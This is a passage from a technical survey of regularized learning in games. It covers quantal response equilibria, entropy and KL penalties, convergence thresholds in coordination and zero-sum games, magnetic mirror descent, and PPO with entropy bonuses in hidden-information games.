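They simplify with m = 2p − 1 and n = 2q − 1, which measure how far each player leans toward A:

m = tanh(n/2τ) and n = tanh(m/2τ).

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped curve with slope 1 at zero that flattens on both sides. Because it always rises, m > n would imply n > m, so the two must be equal and m = tanh(m/(2τ)). The curve tanh(m/(2τ)) has slope 1/(2τ) at m = 0. If τ is at least 0.5, this slope is at most 1, and the only solution is m = 0, where both players choose each action with probability 1/2. If τ is below 0.5, the slope at zero is greater than 1, and the equation also has one positive and one negative solution.

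| τ | QREs with an entropy bonus (probability of A) | Equilibria with a reference policy of 0.8 on A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.899 |
| 0.4 | 0.145, 0.5, 0.855 | 0.978 |
| 0.2 | 0.007, 0.5, 0.993 | 0.038, 0.253, 0.998 |
| 0.1 | 0.00005, 0.5, 0.99995 | 0.0002, 0.413, 0.99999 |

*Sharp Spectral Thresholds for Logit Fixed Points* (Wang, 2026) derives the same threshold for a population choosing between two actions. Under the Q-learning dynamics, a small lean toward A that both players share grows at the rate ½ − τ, so it dies out when τ is above ½. When τ is below ½, the players drift to whichever convention they leaned toward at the start.

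Above τ = 0.5 the players match only half the time, while at τ = 0.4 they match 75% of the time in either outer QRE. The bound of τ log n on the gain from deviating does not capture this loss. Both players randomizing evenly is an exact Nash equilibrium, so neither can gain by deviating alone, although both would gain if they changed strategies together.

In zero-sum games the payoff terms cancel, which rules out a second QRE. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (2026) gives a short proof. In the coordination game the terms instead add up to a positive amount, because each player's move toward A makes A better for the other.

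If the players have different temperatures, this game has a single QRE exactly when the product of the temperatures is at least 0.25. A player who chooses very randomly can therefore compensate for one who responds sharply. *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (2017) studies two-action coordination games in general and defines a critical temperature for one player that depends on the other's. This critical temperature usually has no closed formula.

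### Choosing a convention with a reference policy

Now replace the entropy bonus with a KL penalty toward a policy that plays A with probability 0.8. The condition for Row becomes

log(p/(1 − p)) = log 4 + (2q − 1)/τ,

and likewise for Column. The constant log 4 shifts the S-shaped curve toward A. At τ = 0.4 the shift removes both the fair-coin equilibrium and the one near B, and the players match 96% of the time. In the worked zero-sum game, the same reference policy made Row exploitable. Here it helps both players, because it tells each of them what the other is likely to do. A reference policy learned from human games can do the same for human conventions in Diplomacy.

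The reference policy has less influence over which equilibrium players reach as the penalty shrinks. Below τ ≈ 0.225, a stable equilibrium near B reappears because the payoff from matching a partner who plays B outweighs the penalty for leaving the reference policy. To rule out B at τ = 0.1, the reference policy would have to put more than 99.7% on A. A reference policy with less weight on A still affects where learning ends up. At τ = 0.1, players who start with the same policy as each other go to A if they initially play it more than 41.3% of the time, compared with 50% without a reference policy. At τ = 0.01 the threshold is 49.3%, and the reference policy hardly matters except as a starting point.

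The order in which a programmer changes the temperature also matters. Suppose the players have settled on B at τ = 0.1 and the temperature slowly rises. They stay near B until τ passes 0.225, by which time they play A 13% of the time, and then jump to an equilibrium where they play A 99.7% of the time. Lowering the temperature again does not bring them back to B. *Hysteresis effects of changing parameters of noncooperative games* (2010) describes such jumps in the "battle of the sexes", a coordination game in which the players prefer different conventions. The number of QREs in that game switches between one and three, and a tiny change in temperature can make play jump.

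Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* that small errors in estimated payoffs can cause similar jumps in an algorithm that computes a Nash equilibrium at every step. To address this, they combine quantal responses with risk aversion, and they prove that the resulting policies change smoothly with the payoffs. The coordination game shows that an entropy bonus alone would not guarantee such smoothness at low temperatures.

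### Temperatures that force a single equilibrium

When the temperature τ is high enough, the logit response is a contraction, meaning a map that brings any two points closer together by at least a fixed factor. A contraction has exactly one fixed point, and applying it repeatedly leads there from any starting point. Wang's proof multiplies two bounds. When payoffs change, the logit response changes by at most 1/(2τ) times as much, measured by Euclidean length. When the players' policies change, their payoffs change by at most W times as much, where W depends on the game and ignores shifts common to all of a player's actions. The combined map is a contraction if W/(2τ) is below 1. The usual earlier argument used 1/τ for the first bound and so required twice the temperature.

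In the coordination game, W is 1, so the rule requires τ above 0.5, which is exactly the threshold above which the extra equilibria disappear. In the worked zero-sum game, W is 3 and the rule requires τ above 1.5, although Q-learning converges there at every positive temperature. The rule depends only on how strongly the players affect each other, not on whether their interests agree or conflict.

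*Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-Learning Dynamics* (Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras, 2023) proves that in any finite game with N players, the Q-learning dynamics converge to a unique QRE if every player's temperature exceeds δ(N − 1), where δ is the most that one opponent's change of action can alter the payoff of any action. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and a single opponent can move them across that whole range, then δ = 1, and a ten-player game needs temperatures above 9. At those temperatures, the odds between a player's best and worst actions are at most exp(1/9), or about 1.12 to 1, so the players converge to nearly uniform play.

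The number of players matters less if each one interacts with only a few others. *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* replaces N − 1 in this bound with the player's number of neighbours. In a coordination game where each player earns 1 for every neighbour it matches, a fully connected network has a single QRE only when τ is at least (N − 1)/2. On a ring, where each player has two neighbours, τ = 1 is enough for any number of players. *Convergence and Connectivity* (Leonte, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to random networks in which every link carries the same game. In its simulations on sparse networks, learning converged with 200 agents.

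Teams of language models face a version of this problem when more than one way of dividing the work is consistent. In *DICE*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report that such teams oscillate or drift between conventions, and they add entropy terms to the objective to select one. Their proof of uniqueness requires the entropy terms to outweigh the agents' influence on each other. They call this condition conservative for large models and treat it mainly as a design principle. The method raised accuracy on reasoning and planning tasks by an average of 4.3 percentage points when it controlled the prompts of frozen models and 8.5 points when it fine-tuned the models. These gains support the method but do not show that the trained teams had only one equilibrium.

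### Following the equilibrium as the temperature falls

Another approach is to start at a high temperature, where the QRE is unique, and follow that equilibrium as τ falls to zero. McKelvey and Palfrey showed that in almost every game this path leads to one particular Nash equilibrium. The symmetric coordination game is an exception, because its path forks at τ = 0.5 and the symmetry gives no reason to choose either branch.

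The path does not always lead to the equilibrium the players prefer. In a stag hunt, two hunters each choose stag or hare. Stag pays 4 if both choose it and 0 to a hunter who chooses it alone, while hare always pays 3. Against a partner who tosses a fair coin, stag pays only 2 on average, so the path moves toward hare from the start. The probability of stag is 0.28 at τ = 2 and 0.06 at τ = 1, and it goes to zero as τ does. QREs near the better equilibrium exist only below τ ≈ 0.28, and no continuous path connects them to this one. Game theorists call the hare equilibrium risk-dominant because hare is the better choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either option. Garrido-Merchán lists the selection of risk-dominant equilibria over better-paying ones among the known failures of noisy independent learning.

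With a KL penalty, the path starts from the reference policy instead of the uniform policy. If the reference policy plays stag with probability 0.8, stag pays 3.2 against it, and the path leads to the better equilibrium. The path leads to the worse equilibrium if this probability is below 0.75.

An entropy bonus also implicitly sets a reference policy, the uniform one, which depends on how a programmer lists the actions. Listing four equivalent ways to hunt stag and one way to hunt hare has the same effect as the reference policy that puts probability 0.8 on stag. The logit path can also depend on actions that no equilibrium uses. *Equilibrium notions and framing effects* (2010) examines a coordination game in which matching pays $1.80 or $0.90 and players can instead choose a safe option. No Nash equilibrium includes the safe option, but a payoff attached to it affects whether the logit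 path reaches the better convention.

### A single equilibrium that learning does not reach

A unique QRE does not guarantee that learning converges. In a game James Jordan introduced in 1993, three players each choose H or T. The first wants to match the second, the second wants to match the third, and the third wants to mismatch the first. Each player gets 1 for succeeding and 0 for failing. If the first player favors H, the third favors T, which leads the second and then the first to favor T as well. Favoring either side therefore leads the first player to favor the other, so in the only QRE at any temperature, all three players choose H and T with equal probability.

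Let x, y and z be the players' log-odds of H. Near fair coins, the Q-learning equations are approximately

dx/dt = y/2 − τx, dy/dt = z/2 − τy, dz/dt = −x/2 − τz.

Without the τ terms, one combination of the three shrinks at rate ½, while the other two form a spiral that grows at rate ¼. A temperature of τ lowers every growth rate by τ, so the spiral winds inward when τ is above ¼. When τ is below ¼, it winds outward, and learning fails to converge to the only equilibrium from almost every starting point.

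Lloyd Shapley's earlier example has two players with three actions each. Row wants to match Column, and Column wants to be one step ahead of Row in a fixed cycle of the actions. In 1964 Shapley showed that fictitious play does not converge in this game. With payoffs of 1 and 0, the same calculation gives a growth rate of 1/6 near uniform play.

Without a penalty, the growth rates at a mixed equilibrium add up to zero, because a player's own policy does not affect the payoffs of its own actions. If all the rates are zero, as in zero-sum games, play circles the equilibrium, and any positive temperature makes it spiral inward. If some are positive, the temperature has to exceed the largest for the equilibrium to be stable.

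| Game | Mixed equilibrium is stable under Q-learning above | Logit response is a contraction above | Bound δ(N − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked zero-sum game | 0 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Shapley's game | 0.17 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Jordan's game | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Coordination game | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The first column gives the temperature thresholds for convergence when play starts near the equilibrium. The thresholds in the other two columns guarantee convergence from any starting point and can be several times as high.

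*Endogenous Barriers to Learning* (Compte, 2025) uses this loss of stability to predict how well people learn. It starts from uniform play and lowers the temperature in small steps as long as repeated logit responses converge. The point where they stop converging is the "barrier to learning". The reasoning is that players can estimate payoffs precisely only while others' behaviour is stationary. Multiplying all payoffs by a constant does not change the predicted policies, whereas it can change predictions made with a fixed temperature. Compte finds that the predicted policies fit most of the experimental games he considers, including the centipede game and the traveller's dilemma.

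The barrier depends on how quickly players adjust. In the worked zero-sum game, the procedure would stop at τ ≈ 1.41 because repeated logit responses overshoot below that temperature. Gradual Q-learning has no barrier in this game. Compte acknowledges that slower adjustment would move the predictions closer to Nash equilibrium.

### Chaos in larger games

With more actions or players, learning can be chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in starting policies grow until prediction becomes impossible. Sato and colleagues found chaos in 2002 in rock-paper-scissors with altered payoffs for ties. *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (Galla and Farmer, 2011) examined how common chaos is by simulating learning in randomly generated two-player games with 50 actions per player. The learning rule is equivalent to Q-learning with softmax choice at temperature α/β, where α is the rate at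 which players forget old payoffs and β is how sharply they respond to accumulated ones.

The outcome depended mainly on this ratio and on the correlation between the players' payoffs. Learning usually converged when the game was close to zero-sum and memory was short. With long memory and weakly or negatively correlated payoffs, the policies followed cycles or chaotic paths. In one chaotic run, actions that were sometimes highly likely had probabilities as low as 10⁻⁷² at other times. With long memory and positively correlated payoffs, there were many stable fixed points, as in the coordination game. Galla and Farmer compared their parameters with estimates from human experiments and concluded that real players may be near or inside the chaotic region, although most of those experiments used small games.

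Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the study to more players. Using methods from statistical physics for games with very many actions, they found that the range of parameters where learning reliably converges to a single point shrinks toward nothing as the number of players grows. Even zero-sum payoffs do not help much. With two players, chaos in zero-sum games appears only as the temperature goes to zero, but with three or more it appears over a range of positive temperatures.

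This does not contradict the convergence theorem, which covers network games made up of two-player interactions. Without that structure, the zero-sum condition barely restricts games with three or more players. For example, any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a player who has no choices and whose payoff is the negative of the other two players' total. Random games are also a hard test, since each player's payoff depends in an arbitrary way on every other player's action.

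### Games that are nearly zero-sum

Many competitive games are only approximately zero-sum, and even small departures can produce cycles or chaos. Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras (2023), in *Beyond Strict Competition*, show that play nevertheless stays in a limited region if the temperature is not too low. They measure the distance between two games by the largest difference δ in what any player would gain from the same change of policy. Suppose a game lies within δ of a zero-sum network game. The total KL divergence of the players' policies from the QRE of the zero-sum game is then eventually at most

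Nδ/τ,

where τ is the lowest temperature among the N players.

This follows from the zero-sum proof, except that the payoff terms no longer cancel and can leave up to δ per player. Entropy reduces the total divergence at a rate of at least τ times its current size, while the leftover payoffs add at most Nδ, so the divergence falls whenever it exceeds Nδ/τ. The policies may keep moving inside the region forever.

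If a game is within 0.01 of the worked zero-sum game, this guarantees that two players at τ = 1 end up within a total divergence of 0.02 from the zero-sum game's QRE. At a distance of 0.05 the bound is 0.1, which is too loose to be useful because players who flip fair coins are already within 0.076 of that QRE. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 multiplies each bound by ten.

### What can be learned without a payoff penalty

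A penalty that applies only to the update, as in FTRL, leaves the growth rates at a mixed equilibrium unchanged. These rates add up to zero, so they cannot all be negative, and learning never pulls play into the equilibrium from every direction. *The Equivalence of Dynamic and Strategic Stability under Regularized Learning in Games* (Boone and Mertikopoulos, 2023) reviews results showing that only strict Nash equilibria are both stable and attracting under these rules. In a strict equilibrium, every player has exactly one best response and therefore does not mix. Both conventions in the coordination game are strict equilibria, but the worked zero-sum game has none.

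For games of the second kind, Boone and Mertikopoulos characterize sets of policies instead of single points. They call a collection of action lists, one for each player, closed under better replies if, whenever everyone keeps to the lists, switching to an action outside them lowers that player's payoff. They prove that the policies using only the listed actions form a stable and attracting set exactly when the lists have this property. For example, if each player in the worked game had a very bad third action, learning would quickly eliminate it and then continue to circle among mixtures of H and T. The theorem therefore predicts which actions survive, but not how often players use them.

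In *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational*, So and Ma (2025) ask which mixed equilibria players can still approximate with smoothed best responses, of which the logit response is the standard example. Their condition, uniform stability, describes equilibria around which unpenalized play circles without spiralling outward under a broad class of learning rules. If the condition holds throughout a neighbourhood of the equilibrium, players who start nearby can get as close as they like by smoothing less and taking smaller steps, with an error of order 1/√T after T steps. If it fails at the equilibrium itself, some smoothed rules cannot get closer than a certain distance at any step size.

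So and Ma also prove that a mixed equilibrium is locally efficient, in a limited sense, if it satisfies the condition in a neighbourhood. No nearby joint change of policies makes every player better off, ignoring effects on a player's payoff that its own choice cannot influence. The fair-coin equilibrium of the coordination game fails this test, since both players gain if they lean towards the same action. The equilibrium of the worked zero-sum game passes, because one player's gain is the other's loss.

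Players can do better when learning fails to converge. In *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-Learning Dynamics*, Hussain and colleagues give a condition under which the players' total payoff, averaged over a path that never settles, exceeds their total payoff at the equilibrium. In some of the games they test, more exploration makes the players converge but lowers their payoffs.

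## Magnetic mirror descent in two-player zero-sum games

The convergence theorem for Q-learning in zero-sum games assumes continuous time and a single move per player, but programs learn in discrete steps and usually play games with many moves. *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria* (Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues, 2022) closes much of this gap with an algorithm called magnetic mirror descent (MMD).

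### The update

At step t, each player computes the expected payoff u_t(a) of every action a against the opponent's current policy. The player then switches to the policy π that maximizes

Σ π(a)u_t(a) − τKL(π ‖ ρ) − (1/η)KL(π ‖ π_t).

The first penalty pulls the new policy toward a fixed reference policy ρ, the "magnet". Its weight is the temperature τ, which Sokota and colleagues write as α. The second penalty, with step size η, keeps the new policy close to the current one, π_t. It disappears once the policy stops changing, so it affects the path of learning but not the equilibrium.

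Setting the derivative to zero, as for a single KL penalty, gives

π_{t+1}(a) ∝ [π_t(a) ρ(a)^(ητ) exp(ηu_t(a))]^(1/(1+ητ)).

The formula is easier to read in logarithms. With w = ητ/(1+ητ), and up to a constant that is the same for every action,

log π_{t+1}(a) = (1 − w) log π_t(a) + w[log ρ(a) + u_t(a)/τ].

The bracket is the log of the player's KL-regularized response to the opponent's current policy. Each step moves the player a fraction w of the way toward that response. If the magnet is uniform, the step is the same as the discrete Q-learning step with softmax choice and learning rate w, so a convergence proof for MMD also applies to that form of Q-learning.

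In the worked game, setting τ = 1 and η = 1/9 with a uniform magnet gives w = 0.1. At each step, Row's log-odds of H become 0.9 times their old value plus 0.1(6q − 2), and Column's become 0.9 times their old value plus 0.1(2 − 6p). Both players start with fair coins, so both log-odds start at 0. Row's and Column's log-odds are 0.1 and −0.1 after the first step, 0.175 and −0.205 after the second, and 0.227 and −0.311 after the third.

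| Step | Row's probability of H | Column's probability of H | Total KL divergence from the QRE | Guaranteed upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.076 | 0.076 |
| 1 | 0.525 | 0.475 | 0.063 | 0.068 |
| 2 | 0.544 | 0.449 | 0.052 | 0.061 |
| 3 | 0.556 | 0.423 | 0.043 | 0.055 |
| 10 | 0.541 | 0.298 | 0.012 | 0.026 |
| 20 | 0.463 | 0.284 | 0.002 | 0.009 |

Row first moves away from its QRE probability of 0.466 because Column still plays H too often, but the total divergence falls at every step.

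### The convergence theorem

The last column comes from the main theorem of Sokota and colleagues. If the step size satisfies η ≤ τ/L², where L is the largest absolute payoff (3 in the worked game), each step divides the bound on the total KL divergence from the equilibrium by 1 + ητ. This is called linear last-iterate convergence because the current policies approach the equilibrium and the bound shrinks by a constant factor. A non-uniform magnet gives the same guarantee for the corresponding KL-regularized equilibrium.

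The proof extends the argument for Q-learning to discrete steps. Write π* for the equilibrium policies and sum every divergence over both players. Suppose for a moment that each player could compute payoffs against the opponent's next policy. The payoff terms would then cancel, and the total divergence KL(π* ‖ π) would fall in one step by at least

KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t) + ητ[KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) + KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π*)].

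In reality the players respond to current policies, which are one step out of date. Sokota and colleagues show that this costs at most

KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t) + η²L²KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π*).

The first terms of the gain and the loss cancel. The second term of the loss is no larger than the last term of the gain if η²L² ≤ ητ, which is the step-size condition. This leaves a gain of ητKL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}), which gives the factor 1 + ητ.

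The gain comes from the penalty making a zero-sum game strongly monotone. At τ = 0 the game is no longer strongly monotone, and nothing offsets the error from outdated payoffs. The permitted step size is then zero, and any positive step size makes play spiral outward. In the worked game with η = 1/9 and no penalty, a small distance from the Nash equilibrium grows by about 1.1% per step and roughly triples in 100 steps.

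Low temperatures require more steps for the same reason. At the largest permitted step size, the bound shrinks by a factor of 1 + (τ/L)² per step, so the number of steps needed to guarantee a given reduction grows with the square of L/τ. In the worked game, a thousandfold reduction is guaranteed after 66 steps at τ = 1 and about 6,200 at τ = 0.1.

The condition is conservative, however. Near the QRE of the worked game at τ = 1, the method converges with step sizes up to about 2.2, twenty times the theorem's limit. Some limit is necessary because a very large η makes each player move straight to the logit response, and repeated logit responses do not converge in this game.

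The choice of magnet also affects how far the players must move during learning. Kubicek and colleagues prove that the total KL divergence of the equilibrium from the magnet is at most ε/τ, where ε is the sum of the two players' exploitabilities when they play the magnet. Players who start at a magnet close to Nash therefore start close to the regularized equilibrium. With fair coins as the magnet in the worked game, ε is 1, so the bound at τ = 1 is 1, while the actual divergence is 0.076.

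### Convergence by looking ahead

Cen, Wei and Chi had already proved linear convergence to the QRE in one-shot games, using extragradient methods. An extragradient method takes a trial step, computes payoffs at the trial policies, and uses those payoffs to take the real step from the original policies. Each player therefore responds to an estimate of the opponent's next policy, which removes most of the error that MMD's penalty has to offset. Cen and colleagues' other method avoids a payoff evaluation by using the previous payoffs to form this estimate. Both methods take two policy steps per iteration, while MMD takes one and needs about as much computation as ordinary mirror descent.

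A penalty is a convenient way to make the current policy converge, but looking ahead can also produce convergence without one. In the worked game with η = 1/9 and τ = 0, an extragradient step shrinks a small distance from the Nash equilibrium by about 1.1%, while the plain step increases it by about 1.1%. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) cites linear convergence rates in one-shot zero-sum games for optimistic gradient methods, which also look ahead. Those rates depend on the particular payoff matrix, whereas MMD's depends only on the temperature, the step size and the largest payoff. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) gives another method, a general construction that turns the average policies of one learning algorithm into the current policies of another.

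### QRE and agent QRE

When a player moves several times, a QRE of the whole game treats each complete plan as a single action and applies the entropy bonus to the probabilities of the plans. A plan lists an action for every decision point the player might reach. An agent QRE, which McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1998, instead gives each decision point its own entropy bonus, as if a separate agent made each decision. Each agent considers the payoffs that follow from its action but not the bonuses at later decision points.

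Suppose a player can stop or continue. If the player continues, a coin toss leads to one of two further decision points, each with three actions. Every outcome has a payoff of zero. The player has one plan that involves stopping and 3 × 3 = 9 that involve continuing, all equally likely in the QRE, so the player stops with probability 1/10. In the agent QRE, the player stops with probability 1/2, because stopping and continuing have the same payoff.

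A third definition adds the bonus to the reward at each decision point the player reaches, and subtracts the opponent's bonuses to keep the game zero-sum. Sokota and colleagues call the result a MiniMaxEnt equilibrium. Continuing is then worth τ log 3, so the player stops with probability 1/4. None of these probabilities depends on the temperature. An entropy bonus can therefore lead to quite different policies in the same game, depending on where a programmer puts it.

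The convergence theorem covers the QRE over plans. Listing the plans is impractical because their number can grow exponentially with the number of decision points, so Sokota and colleagues use the sequence form, which records, for each action at each decision point, the product of the player's own probabilities along the path up to and including that action. The expected payoff is linear in each player's list of products, as it is in each player's mixed strategy in a one-shot game. The entropy of the plans becomes a sum of the entropies at the decision points, each weighted by the player's own probability of playing toward that point. MMD then converges linearly, and a program can calculate each update by working backwards from the end of the game. Earlier methods for this problem either needed second derivatives or converged only in their averages.

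By contrast, reinforcement learning programs usually store action probabilities at each decision point and update them using Q-values, the expected payoffs of the actions given that play has reached that point. Sokota and colleagues also apply the MMD update in this form but have no proof that it converges. When the magnet is uniform, the update's fixed points are the agent QREs.

A change at one decision point affects the whole game by the change in Q-value multiplied by the probability that the opponent and chance bring play to that point. Game theorists call this product a counterfactual value, and the payoff terms cancel when the updates use counterfactual values. A Q-value leaves out the probability, which changes as the opponent learns, so the proof for the sequence form does not apply to updates that use Q-values.

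### Experiments with exact payoffs

Sokota and colleagues first tested MMD on single turns of a two-player variant of Diplomacy, a board game with simultaneous moves. They treated each turn as a one-shot game, with payoffs from an existing value network and up to 50 actions per player. When each algorithm used the largest step size its theory permits, MMD converged faster than the two methods of Cen and colleagues. All three converged faster with step sizes larger than that.

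They then tested both versions on four small games with hidden information. Kuhn poker has three cards, and Leduc poker has six cards and two betting rounds. In Liar's Dice, players bid on dice rolled in private, and in Dark Hex, each player tries to connect two sides of a board without seeing the opponent's stones. The sequence-form version converged linearly in all four games, as the theorem predicts. The version with Q-values also converged to the agent QRE in every game and at every temperature they tried. Its error sometimes rose temporarily but fell roughly linearly over longer periods. These results are good evidence of convergence in small games with exact payoffs, but they do not rule out failures elsewhere.

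To approach a Nash equilibrium, Sokota and colleagues either lowered the temperature in proportion to 1/√t or moved the magnet slowly toward the current policy. They compared both versions of MMD with counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), a standard method for solving poker games. CFR tracks how much better each action would have done at each decision point, and its average policy converges to Nash. Both versions performed about as well as CFR or better, but CFR+, an improved variant of CFR, was the strongest overall. MMD reached an exploitability of about 0.08 in Leduc poker in under 1,000 iterations, compared with about 200,000 for the earlier method of Perolat and colleagues. Moving the magnet was sometimes much faster than lowering the temperature.

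MMD did less well with sampled payoffs. A sampling version of CFR generally beat it when neither method reduced the noise in its estimates. Sokota and colleagues tuned step sizes and temperatures separately for each game in many of these tests, so the results show what MMD can achieve after some tuning.

Sokota and colleagues' theorem assumes a fixed magnet and temperature, so it does not cover the versions of MMD that change one of them to approach a Nash equilibrium. Kubicek and colleagues write that changing either one leads to a Nash equilibrium in one-shot games and in the sequence form, but this does not follow from the theorem. Sokota and colleagues list both cases as open problems, and *NashDreamer* (2026) reports that no convergence results are known for either. Other algorithms of the same family do have such proofs. *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit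 feedback using the log-barrier* (2026) proves convergence in one-shot games for a regularized mirror descent that measures distance with a logarithmic barrier instead of entropy and whose penalty shrinks roughly as t^(−1/4).

### Experiments with neural networks

For larger games, Sokota and colleagues built MMD into PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and trained neural networks by self-play. They tested this on 3×3 Dark Hex and Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, in which players cannot see each other's marks. Exact exploitability required too much computation, so they trained another network for 10 million steps to beat each finished policy. In the table, 1 means that this opponent always won, and 0 means that it only broke even. The comparison method, neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), learns best responses to an average of past policies.

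| Policy | 3×3 Dark Hex | Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| NFSP, 10 million steps | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| MMD, 1 million steps | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| MMD, 10 million steps | 0.20 | 0.15 |

MMD also beat NFSP head to head, by an average of 0.12 points per game in Dark Hex and 0.27 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe. PPO with default settings was more exploitable than random play. Later work revisits this result with better-tuned settings.

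A trained opponent can miss weaknesses, so these figures are lower bounds on exploitability, apart from sampling error. The comparison was also uneven because Sokota and colleagues tuned MMD's step size and temperature but left the other algorithms at their defaults. NFSP, however, had the advantage of access to the list of legal moves. In more recent tests against tuned baselines, including MMD, *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, 2026) reports more than 15% lower exploitability for a PPO-style method.

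### Later proofs for sampled play and several moves

MMD's theorem assumes exact expected payoffs. Convergence of the current policy is harder to prove when players see only the outcomes of sampled actions. *The Harder Path* (2026) analyses regularized mirror descent with this feedback in one-shot zero-sum games. A higher temperature again speeds up convergence but moves the equilibrium away from Nash.

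In games with several moves, convergence is easier to prove for the average policy than for the current one. Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2023), in *Local and adaptive mirror descents in extensive-form games*, run mirror descent separately at each decision point, using games in which the learning player follows a fixed sampling policy. After T games, the exploitability of the average policy is of order 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors. Their theorem does not show that the current policy converges.

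Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024), in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, prove a result for policies that players actually use during training. Their algorithm, QFR, learns from complete sampled games. It avoids dividing payoffs by the probability of reaching a decision point, a common correction that produces huge estimates when the probability is small. Three changes make the proof work:

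- The algorithm weights each Q-value by the probability that both players and chance lead to the decision point. Sampling games gives this weighting automatically, because play visits likely points more often.
- The entropy bonus or other regularizer at each decision point has the same weight. In the sequence form, by contrast, the weight includes only the player's own probabilities.
- Learning rates increase with depth in the game. Policies at early decision points change slowly, so later ones can adapt to a nearly stable situation.

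Each player must also keep a minimum amount of exploration at every decision point. Over T steps, the divergences from the regularized equilibrium add up to order √T, ignoring logarithms, so at least one policy pair must have a divergence of order 1/√T or less. This is best-iterate convergence, which is weaker than last-iterate convergence because the final policies may be worse than earlier ones. Liu and colleagues suggest finding a good pair by checking exploitability regularly, but exploitability is infeasible to compute in large games.

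In experiments with sampled play on the same four games, QFR beat MMD and sampling versions of CFR. The experiments used one learning rate for all decision points, so the increasing rates seem to matter more for the proof than in practice.

*Policy Gradient Methods Converge Globally in Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games* (Kalogiannis and Farina, 2025) works directly with the action probabilities at each decision point. A player's expected payoff multiplies the probabilities of its own successive actions, so it is not concave in those probabilities, and the usual arguments fail. Kalogiannis and Farina use results from nonconvex optimization to prove that regularized policy gradient converges when the players take turns updating. They describe the work as preliminary. Their theorem explains why regularized learning at individual decision points can reach an equilibrium, but it does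 not cover the simultaneous MMD steps that Sokota and colleagues tested.

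## PPO with an entropy bonus in hidden-information games

When Sokota and colleagues tested magnetic mirror descent (MMD), proximal policy optimization (PPO) with default settings was more exploitable than random play. PPO's defaults in common libraries include little or no entropy bonus. With a larger bonus, PPO has rough equivalents of all three terms of MMD, and in later experiments it performs about as well as MMD.

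### How PPO works

In self-play, one round of PPO has four steps:

1. The current policy plays a batch of games against itself.
2. For each action taken, the program estimates the advantage A, which is how much better the action did than the policy's average from the same situation. A second network, the critic, predicts that average.
3. The program adjusts the policy network so that actions with positive advantages become more likely and actions with negative advantages less likely. It usually goes over the batch several times.
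4. The program discards the batch and plays again with the new policy.

The advantages describe the old policy, so they become unreliable if step 3 changes the policy too much. PPO therefore computes the ratio r of an action's new probability to its old one and maximizes the average of

min(rA, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A),

where the clip function cuts r off at the two limits. With ε = 0.2, an action with an old probability of 0.30 and a positive advantage adds nothing further once its probability reaches 0.36. If the advantage is negative, the limit is 0.24. An entropy bonus adds c times the policy's entropy in each visited situation, where c is the entropy coefficient.

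Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, match these parts to MMD:

| Purpose | MMD | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the expected payoff | Σ π(a)u(a) | Ratio times advantage |
| Keep the policy random | −τKL(π ‖ ρ), with ρ uniform | c times the entropy |
| Limit the size of the update | −(1/η)KL(π ‖ π_t) | Clipping |

### Where the match is loose

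MMD's last penalty grows smoothly as the new policy moves away from the old one. PPO's clipping has no effect until a sample's probability ratio r reaches a limit, and then it only stops that sample from pushing r further. Other samples can still move r past the limit, because they change the same network.

One variant of PPO replaces clipping with a KL penalty, KL(π_t ‖ π), in the opposite direction to MMD's. Ota, Osa and colleagues (2026) show in *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* that MMD's direction combined with an entropy bonus gives a simple formula for the new policy, whereas the opposite direction leads to an equation with no elementary solution. Rudolph and colleagues think the direction matters for high-precision calculations in small games but perhaps not for neural networks.

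It matters more whether the entropy bonus is added to the loss or to the reward, because learning leads toward an agent QRE in the first case and a MiniMaxEnt equilibrium in the second. Rudolph and colleagues' PPO adds it to the loss, which step 3 optimizes. If every situation had its own parameters, any point where training came to rest with all actions in use would therefore be a logit response to the Q-values in each situation, which is an agent QRE.

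Much of the existing theory also does not cover entropy in the loss. *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025), a study of teams with hidden information, notes that earlier work on convergence rates covers only entropy terms that are gradients of an objective function. An entropy bonus in the loss is generally not such a gradient, because it ignores how the policy affects which situations come up.

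The coefficient c is also not quite a temperature, because Rudolph and colleagues' program normalizes the advantages, dividing them by their standard deviation σ. Dividing payoffs by σ while leaving the bonus unchanged has the same effect as multiplying the bonus by σ, so the temperature in payoff units is cσ. If σ is 0.4, a coefficient of 0.05 gives a temperature of 0.02. Since σ changes during training, the temperature changes even when c is constant.

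Finally, a network shares its parameters across situations, so an update for one situation changes the policy in others. Fan and Farina note that no general convergence theorem exists for PPO with such networks.

### How much entropy stability requires

Ota and colleagues prove a new convergence condition for the MMD update with a uniform magnet in one-shot zero-sum games. Players who start close enough to the QRE converge to it if

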